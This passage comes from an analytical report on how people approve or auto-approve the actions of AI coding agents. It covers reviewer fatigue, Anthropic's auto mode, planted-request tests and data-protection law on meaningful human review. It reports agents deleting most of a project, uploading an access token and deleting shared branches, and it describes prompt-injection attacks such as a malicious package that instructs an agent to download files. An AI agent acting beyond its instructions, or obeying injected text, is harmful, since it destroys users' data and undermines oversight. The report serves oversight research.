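Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers, but they may not stop it more often overall, because they see approval prompts in fewer sessions and so may reject fewer actions. Suppose that sessions with prompts have three per turn, and that users reject 7% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in March 2026. Suppose also that Anthropic doesn't count those rejections as interruptions. Newcomers, who see prompts in 80% of sessions, would then stop the agent about 22 times per 100 turns, through five interruptions and 17 rejections. Experienced users, who see prompts in 60% of sessions, would also stop it about 22 times, through nine interruptions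 and 13 rejections. With more than three prompts per turn, experienced users would stop the agent less often than newcomers.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The five common reasons that Anthropic lists account for 68% of interruptions, and none is that the agent was about to do damage, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

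### What people approve in advance

Settings files show more directly what people have stopped reviewing. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which approves every command that begins with `python`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so under this rule the agent could delete a folder or upload a file from a Python script without asking.

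Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% of users had a rule that lets almost anything run, which would be nearly everyone who had written one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of users had such a rule. Either way, at least 48% of rule-writers had approved far more than a few routine commands.

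Approval rules that cover far more than the user has seen run are some of the best evidence for fatigue. A developer who has seen the tests run safely 200 times has good reason to approve the test command, but little reason to approve every other program that Python could run. The user may not have chosen such a broad rule deliberately, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt for a long script in which one option is to approve the script and never ask again about `sed -i`, which edits files. A user who picks that option may only want to finish the current task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that such settings "silently widen the trusted surface".

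Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions began in `bypassPermissions` mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once. The 62% would include someone who tried the mode once and never used it again.

Whether bypassing the checks is reckless depends on where the agent is running. It may be sensible in a disposable copy of a project with no passwords and no network access, but it is much riskier on a laptop that can reach the company's customer database. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that letting actions run freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, but notes that the sandbox protects users only if its limits are set correctly. An organisation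 that counts bypassed sessions should therefore also record what the agent could reach in each one.

### Whether review at the end stays careful

Auto-approve is easier to defend if someone checks the finished work carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people continue to check carefully by comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. They studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects.

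| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median wait from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

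Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Few looked like outright rubber stamps, since only five approved every pull request they reviewed. Even in the last tenth, around half of the reviews only left comments, without approving the code or requesting changes.

The researchers tried to rule out several other explanations. The median pull request size stayed about the same, so smaller changes probably don't explain the rise in approvals. In a regression for each reviewer, approval appeared to rise with the number of reviews they had done and barely at all with the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in agents over those months. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts (about nine to ten percentage points), although few reviewers had reviewed more than one agent often enough for a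 direct comparison.

In January 2025, the same pool of reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. The rate for agents had risen to 41.7% by July, but the rate for people had fallen to 29.1% by June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that the agents' code deserved approval. They may have had too much to review, so that requests waited longer and eventually got through. Or they may have stopped inspecting the code closely after approving so much of it. The researchers favour the last explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

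However, a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to criticise in it, so comments should fall as approvals rise even if people read just as carefully. If approving reviews never contained a comment, the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would by itself lower the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, almost the whole observed drop. If approving reviews contained half as many comments as other reviews, the rise would explain about two-fifths of the drop. To separate this effect from less careful reading, the researchers would need to compare comment counts within each type of review.

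The longer wait doesn't settle the question either, because it runs from when the pull request is opened to when it is reviewed and doesn't measure reading time. Yu and colleagues think it mostly reflects a longer queue.

The most important missing evidence is about code quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The weak effect of the calendar date makes a general improvement less likely, but a team that has used an agent for months may also have learned to give it better instructions, which would improve its pull requests as its reviewers gained experience. Counting the approved changes that teams later reversed or repaired would help show whether reviewers had become too lenient. Without that count, the study gives reason to doubt that review at the end makes up for unread prompts, but it doesn't show that such review fails.

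### The reasons people give

Developers describe both trust and fatigue. Of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had repeatedly performed well. But 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and shipped it without reading anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product should not treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants the same answer in future.

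Earned trust should also come with other precautions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Those who gave more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action. But they were no more likely to use safeguards, such as restricted access or extra human review for high-risk changes, in any of 110 comparisons. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited agent actions.

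The kind of work also had little influence on how much autonomy people gave. Differences between activities explained 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. This suggests that autonomy depends more on a developer's general attitude than on the task, but most of the variation was unexplained and could partly reflect individual judgements about particular activities.

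*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes much auto-approve to fatigue, because approving actions manually can mean hundreds of prompts per session. In one reported accident, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Auto-approve contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports collected for the paper, or 28%. Anthropic's figures suggest that between 20% and 40% of Claude Code sessions used auto-approve, so on this rough comparison it isn't clearly overrepresented among the accidents. The reports cover 13 products and include only what people chose to publish, so they cannot show whether auto-approve makes an accident more likely.

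People might make better decisions if they wrote their rules before prompts had tired them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group answered a prompt for every action. A second group saw prompts only for actions that an automated reviewer passed on. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

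The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the group that answered every prompt, but they approved a larger share of the prompts for unrequested actions (66.8% versus 40.3%). These percentages cover different sets of actions because the rules had already settled some cases. That explains only a small part of the gap, since 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in the rule-writing group and 40% in the other.

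The group with fewer prompts approved more, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of prompts were the main problem. Yan could not identify why. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, although they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups. The whole study took about 11 minutes and nobody could lose real money or data, so it is weak evidence about months of prompts at work. It suggests that many people won't commit to firm limits in advance, and that removing some prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful with the rest.

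### How auto-approve changes the log

When people approve routine actions in advance, those actions no longer produce prompts, so the remaining prompts are riskier on average. A careful reviewer's approval rate should therefore fall as auto-approve spreads.

Suppose an agent makes 900 routine requests and 100 risky ones. A careful developer rejects 1% of the routine requests and 20% of the risky ones. The developer could then write narrow allow-rules that cover 800 of the routine requests, or one broad rule, such as `Bash(python:*)`, that covers the same 800 plus 60 of the risky ones.

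| | Prompts that remain | Rejections | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 900 routine, 100 risky | 29 | 97.1% |
| Narrow rules | 100 routine, 100 risky | 21 | 89.5% |
| One broad rule | 100 routine, 40 risky | 9 | 93.6% |

The developer is equally careful in all three cases. With narrow rules, they still reject 20 risky requests, and their approval rate falls only because easy requests are now approved automatically. With the broad rule, the approval rate also falls, but 60 risky requests run without review, including 12 that the developer would have rejected. A developer who rejected 2.9% of prompts at random would have an approval rate of about 97.1% in all three cases.

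An organisation should therefore count rejections of risky requests per 1,000 agent actions, including actions that never produced a prompt. In the example, that rate stays at 20 with narrow rules and falls to 8 with the broad rule.

This makes the rise in Claude Code's approval rate between March and August 2026 somewhat more suspicious. Allow-rules were spreading at the time. If they mainly removed routine prompts, equally careful users should have approved a smaller share of the remaining prompts. However, broad rules may also have removed many risky prompts.

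### Why August 2026 breaks the series

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or their organisation had set a different default. Sessions in auto mode count as auto-approve, so recorded auto-approve use would jump in August even if no user had become more trusting or more tired.

The mix of people who still answer prompts also changed. Suppose ten developers each answer 100 prompts a day. Eight of them approve 98.75% and two cautious ones approve 90%, so the team's approval rate is 97%. If the eight accept the new default and the two stay in Manual mode, the logged rate drops to 90%, although nobody has changed how they answer prompts.

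Auto mode also changed which prompts users see. They still see prompts for actions they have told Claude Code to ask about. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The prompts after that switch come from sessions in which the agent has already tried things that looked dangerous, so a 90% approval rate there would mean something different from 90% in ordinary work.

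Settings files also became harder to interpret. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as the one for Python, but leaves them in the file and applies them again if the user switches modes. A count of broad rules after August would therefore overstate how many actions run without any review.

The change happened in stages. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), so some people had already switched to it before August. According to Anthropic's documentation, version 2.1.283 later extended the default to every plan, although organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Newer versions also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on prompts for shell commands, so a user who wants to approve one command can turn off most later prompts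 with the same click.

An analyst who wants a consistent series should follow the same people in Manual mode, under the same rules and software version, and report auto mode separately. Because the release was staggered, an organisation where some teams switched in August and similar teams switched later could compare how many accidents the two groups had in the months between.

### Signs that would separate trust from fatigue

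If a developer's trust in an agent comes from experience, their auto-approve rules should match that experience. An organisation could measure what share of the actions run under a rule are of a kind the developer had previously approved by hand. A rule that covers only `git push` to the developer's own branch has a clear basis if they have already approved that action 100 times. A rule for every `git` command would also cover force pushes, which they may never have seen. Timing could also help, since a fatigued developer is more likely to write a rule after a burst of prompts late in a long session.

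Earned trust also requires a way to discover when it was misplaced. For each auto-approved session, an organisation could record whether anyone inspected the changes or tested the result before other people relied on it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspected line-by-line changes when they reviewed agents' code. That inspection may miss changes to files outside the project, and 42% of the harmful cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reached beyond the project folder. The paper presents a filesystem that holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, so a later review can still prevent damage. The filesystem can't undo a password being sent, so it prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

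An interruption protects the user only if it arrives in time. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but a forced push may take only a second or two. An analyst can compare timestamps to see whether the user interrupted before or after the risky command ran. Noticing harm quickly may not be enough. In the file-damage reports where the information was available, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of cases involved at least some permanent loss.

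The strongest sign of earned trust would be that a developer auto-approves less after the agent makes an error, because trust that comes from good experiences should shrink after a bad one. If a forced push destroyed a colleague's work, a developer who had been relying on the agent's record should remove the rule that allowed it, or return to Manual mode for similar tasks. The log of mode changes and dated copies of the settings file would show this. A fatigued developer might also switch back after a scare, so the organisation should check whether the change lasts more than a few days and whether it covers the commands that caused the error.

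There is still little evidence on whether people cut back on auto-approve after something goes wrong. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, people who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Neither study followed people before and after an accident of their own. A developer whose agent has never made a visible mistake has had no reason to cut back, so their settings alone can't show whether their trust would respond to evidence.

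## What planted dangerous requests and records of harm reveal

An organisation can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from an ordinary log because nobody has marked which requests were dangerous. It can instead plant requests that look dangerous but can do no harm. If a reviewer rejects 15 of 20 planted requests, the catch rate for those requests is 75%. This calculation doesn't require the base rate or a risk grade for every real request.

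A planted request shows whether the reviewer would stop an action, but not whether stopping it would reduce harm. To measure that, an organisation has to record what goes wrong in real work.

### One dangerous command per tester

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

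The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
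| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The standard error of the human catch rate is √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), or about one percentage point, so the 95% interval extends about two points either way. The same formula gives a similar margin for the automated reviewer, but that margin may be too small. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the automated reviewer was judging the same ones repeatedly, and the 1,053 trials would provide much less information about it than 1,053 different commands would.

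The table also suggests that a person would add little as a second check. Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it allowed. Sending every command it allowed to a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Ghanem argues that organisations should measure whether two checks fail independently rather than assume they do. If these two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 100 commands, slightly fewer than the 110 they did miss.

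Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' drop, but it can't explain why they missed about 83% of the commands before they had time to tire.

The drop is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one planted request, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show each planted request or how many testers saw theirs late. If 100 testers saw theirs late and five caught it, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 2% to 11%.

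Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions to approve, checking a sample of an agent's finished actions catches more than approving every one. A catch rate that falls as volume rises would support this prediction, and Ghanem would count a steady rate as refuting it. Anthropic did not test sampled checks, so the experiment supports only half of the prediction.

### How far the result applies to working developers

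Some of the 910 approvals may reflect a reasonable judgement about the test environment. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone who believes an environment is disposable has good reason to let an agent delete things in it.

Their skill is also unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post about the announcement. Anthropic doesn't report how experienced they were, and experience made a large difference to who found the seeded code defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

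Other features of the experiment should have made the catch rate higher than it would be at work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command at work may look like a reasonable next step. Developers with more at stake may not be much more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but concern was not consistently associated with careful approval.

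Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, which is needed to interpret the 13.6%. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users reject all prompts, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, meaning they could partly distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones. If they rejected 13.6%, d′ was zero and the 143 catches were due to chance.

One planted request per person also can't show how attention was distributed among the testers. One in seven may have read every prompt, in which case an organisation could give the dangerous approvals to those careful readers. Alternatively, each tester may have read only a seventh of the prompts, and the organisation would have to reduce the number of prompts.

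Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It has not released the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect every reviewer to perform like the testers. In March 2026, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In its August announcement, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if a careful person does much better than the testers' 13.6%.

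Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more doubtful about Anthropic's separate claims on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and wanted independent confirmation. His example was a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

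The experiment is strong evidence that showing people a prompt doesn't make them read it, but much weaker evidence that developers catch only 14% of dangerous commands on systems they care about.

### The catch rate depends on what someone plants

The measured catch rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer depends on which dangerous requests are used to test it. In March it caught 94% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 83% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few real cases, the 95% interval for the 83% figure runs from about 70% to 91%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested the same product on tasks where the user's goal was clear but its scope was deliberately ambiguous. It found far more misses than Anthropic had, partly because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review.

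The danger can also be invisible in the request, as in the earlier `python3 setup.py` example. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm.

Each task also had a "safe twin", with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Reviewers that saw only text usually treated the twins alike. One version of the researchers' reviewer saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects. It cut harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Once it could see what the command had done in a disposable copy of the project, it blocked only 1.0% of them. A planted request therefore tests a person fairly only if the prompt, or something the person can easily open, contains evidence of the danger.

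People's answers vary just as much. Of the 34 people in Yan's experiment who answered a prompt for every action, only 12% rejected an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% rejected an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling. A tester could make the same people look negligent or vigilant by choosing which of these actions to plant.

An organisation should therefore choose kinds of danger that its agents really produce and weight each by how common it is. If wᵢ is the share of real dangerous requests that belong to kind i, and cᵢ is the catch rate for that kind, then

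overall catch rate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of obvious dangers and 20% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 50%, but if 90% of the dangers in deployment are subtle, the catch rate there would be 26%.

### Airport screening and rare targets

Airports have planted fake threats for decades. Software called threat image projection adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fake, and otherwise it shows them what they missed. This lets the airport measure how often screeners catch threats during normal work, and gives screeners practice at recognising things that almost never appear.

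Fake images test only one part of an airport checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A planted approval prompt has the same limitation as a fake image, because it doesn't test allow-rules, deny-rules or checks after the action.

Screeners, like anyone searching for something, also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner.

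In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) later let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared because many of the misses had been hasty key presses. Other researchers found that the effect persisted with harder images that resembled luggage, even when people could correct their answers. It also appeared among newly trained airport screeners.

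In the most useful replication for approval prompts, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The effect persisted even among experts whose mistakes could have serious consequences.

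Reading a command differs from searching an image, so these percentages don't apply to agents, but people reviewing commands probably also miss a larger share of dangerous ones when they are rare. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, half of the requests were unsafe, and people shown the conventional prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe ones. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions went beyond the task, and people who answered every prompt rejected 59.6% of those seven. Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command in a whole session, rejected 13.6% of them. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone, but studies with many dangerous requests probably overstate the share that people catch at work.

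Planting dangerous-looking requests makes them less rare, which can raise the catch rate the test is supposed to measure. A developer who answers 2,000 prompts a month would see two dangerous ones if the base rate were 0.1%. Adding 20 planted requests would raise the share that look dangerous to about 1.1%, and 20 of those 22 would be tests. The developer might become more alert, or learn to treat anything alarming as a test. Either way, the measured catch rate would no longer reflect the rate before testing began.

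Anthropic mostly avoided this problem by showing each tester a single planted request. The hospital avoided it by spreading its cases over nine months.

### Running such a test at work

Changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic does, is a safe way to plant a request because the dangerous command never exists outside the prompt. The software must stop the agent from acting on the answer and tell the user the request was a test. Otherwise, a developer who approved a fake force push might spend an hour trying to repair an undamaged project. The log should label planted requests so that analysts can exclude them from the approval rate and the other signals.

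Real near-misses make the best material for planted requests. Anthropic keeps an internal record of them, including cases where an agent deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction and where one uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. An organisation could adapt such cases to the developer's open project, because a command to wipe a database would be too easy to spot if the developer were only correcting a help page.

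Each planted dangerous request should have a harmless counterpart, such as deleting a branch that the user did ask the agent to delete. A reviewer who rejects both has a perfect catch rate but isn't telling them apart. The organisation also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who asks the agent to explain the command has noticed something, even if they haven't rejected it yet.

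Employees should know that tests happen, but not when. Telling them may make them more careful, though the testers' results suggest that knowing about an evaluation is not enough. Punishing individuals for misses would encourage people to reject anything unusual, and developers would warn each other about the requests they had seen. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly, because anyone who learns the cases can prepare for them.

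Small tests produce very uncertain results. If a developer catches three of 20 planted requests, the estimated catch rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 38%. To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin E, an organisation needs about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / E²

planted requests. For a catch rate near 15% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 196.

A team of 50 developers could produce 200 trials in three months if each developer saw four planted requests. If each developer handles 100 prompts a day, about one prompt in 1,500 would be planted, raising the dangerous share from 0.1% to only about 0.17%. The result would describe the team as a whole, because four trials are too few to reveal much about any one person. The margin of error would also be somewhat wider than the formula suggests, because answers from the same developer tend to be similar.

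### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had flagged

Anthropic also compared what happened in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

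Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

This is evidence about harm, which the experiment with testers could not provide. But users chose their own mode, and auto mode was still optional in those months. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advised for critical infrastructure. Manual sessions would then involve production databases more often and have more production-level accidents, even if manual approval made each accident less likely. Later data would have the same problem, perhaps worse, because auto mode is now the default and many people still using manual approval have deliberately chosen it.

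The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose that out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. The shares would match the 6.3% and 2.4% that Anthropic reported, even though auto mode had more sessions with serious harm. The true difference could equally be larger than the published one.

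The grading adds more uncertainty. A model graded how bad the harm was and whether the user had asked for it, and the transcript may have revealed which mode was on. Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders.

Also, a person did not necessarily see the harmful action in a manual session. Part of the gap could come from broad allow-rules, which auto mode ignores, rather than from careless approvals. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to report how many of the harmful actions a person had approved.

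Session length could bias the published comparison against auto mode. Anthropic says that auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, and a longer session offers more chances for something to go wrong. If the auto mode sessions were longer, a comparison per action would favour auto mode even more than the published one does.

Counts of blocked actions are a poor substitute for records of harm. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's March test, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could explain Gusto's figure.

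### Comparing prompts with no prompts

Neither of Anthropic's studies shows whether approval prompts provide protection. The testers could not cause any harm, and the study of flagged sessions compared two kinds of review with each other. Even if manual approval is worse than auto mode, it could prevent a great deal of harm compared with no review, or almost none.

Tests of automated reviewers show why the missing comparison with unreviewed agents matters. Anthropic hired the outside company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each on several models. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. But when Anthropic's latest models ran without review, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer,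 which suggests that review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

Wu, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead an agent to cause harm. With no reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With five existing reviewers that read the text of each command, 14.8% to 18.8% did, and the worst two results were within sampling error of having no reviewer. The researchers' own reviewer, which ran each command in a disposable copy first, reduced harm to 6.7%. With another system, which let the agent act and then decide whether to undo its changes, 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

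The choice of agent affected the rate of harm more than the choice of reviewer did. With a different model and no approval, 52.7% of the tasks ended in harm. An organisation that changed its model and its approval settings in the same month could easily attribute a change in harm to the wrong one.

Measuring the protection that people provide would require the same comparison with people answering the prompts. An organisation could randomly assign developers to work with or without approval prompts for several months, using the same agent, sandbox and backups. Those with prompts should remain free to write allow-rules or turn on auto-approve, because such reactions are part of the effect of prompts. The analyst would count each developer in the group to which they were assigned, whatever they did later. Graders who did not know the group would record lost data, exposed secrets and hours of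 repair. Then

protection = harm per session without prompts − harm per session with prompts.

Adding a third group with an automated reviewer would show whether that reviewer protects better than a person does. The organisation could reasonably run such a trial only where mistakes would do little harm, such as in projects with good backups and no access to customer data, so the result might not apply to riskier systems.

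The trial would also have to be very large, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 sessions without prompts causes serious harm, and prompts halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the organisation would need about 47,000 sessions in each group. If prompts prevented only 13.6% of the harm, matching the testers' catch rate, it would need about 790,000 in each group. Anthropic or OpenAI could run a trial of that size, but few of their customers could.

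A smaller trial could use a simulated company, with fake customers and passwords, and tasks that agents often get wrong. If 19.7% of tasks caused harm without prompts and 14.8% did with them, about 930 tasks in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could then record the damage that followed each approval, which Anthropic's experiment ruled out by design. Participants would know the company was fake, so they might approve more readily than they would with their own work at risk.

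## How regulators and courts have judged records of human review

Regulators and judges have had to rely on internal records, staff training and the accounts of the people affected to decide whether a human reviewer made any difference, because they rarely have a controlled trial. The most developed rules come from European data protection law, under which a company's duties depend on whether a person or a machine made a decision.

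### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities warn that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), quotes these guidelines in its final guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, issued in July 2025.

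A decision can still count as automated even if a person signs off on it. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The UK has kept the test but changed the consequences of failing it. European regulators read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, although the European Commission has tried to change that reading. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed most significant automated decisions if the company offers safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. A company whose reviewers are nominal may therefore have made unlawful decisions in the EU, while in the UK its main failure may be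 not offering the safeguards.

UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a draft of *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) in March. Under the draft, the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. These expectations apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO also wants a record of how the human was involved.

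The consultation on that draft closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO is keeping its previous guidance available until it finishes the update, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code still seemed to be pending in November 2026, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report* included an article on what to expect from it.

### Reviewers who routinely agree

The ICO says in its AI guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, that analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output is a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The ICO wrote this before the law changed in 2026, but it considers that the new wording clarifies its existing position on human involvement.

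Under this test, the ICO looks at whether reviewers routinely agree and also expects the organisation to explain that agreement. This makes the test fairer to careful reviewers than a cutoff for the approval rate, but the explanation would be hard to draw from agent logs, which don't record why a person answered "Yes".

The ICO applied its test to employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of them told the ICO that the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores and chose who went through. In a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, the software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, even though the manager may have assessed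 the green candidates properly.

This is stricter than Herley's argument for saving effort, because each rejected candidate is separately entitled to a proper review. An average across the manager's decisions would hide the candidates who did not get one.

### Over-reliance and logging in the EU AI Act

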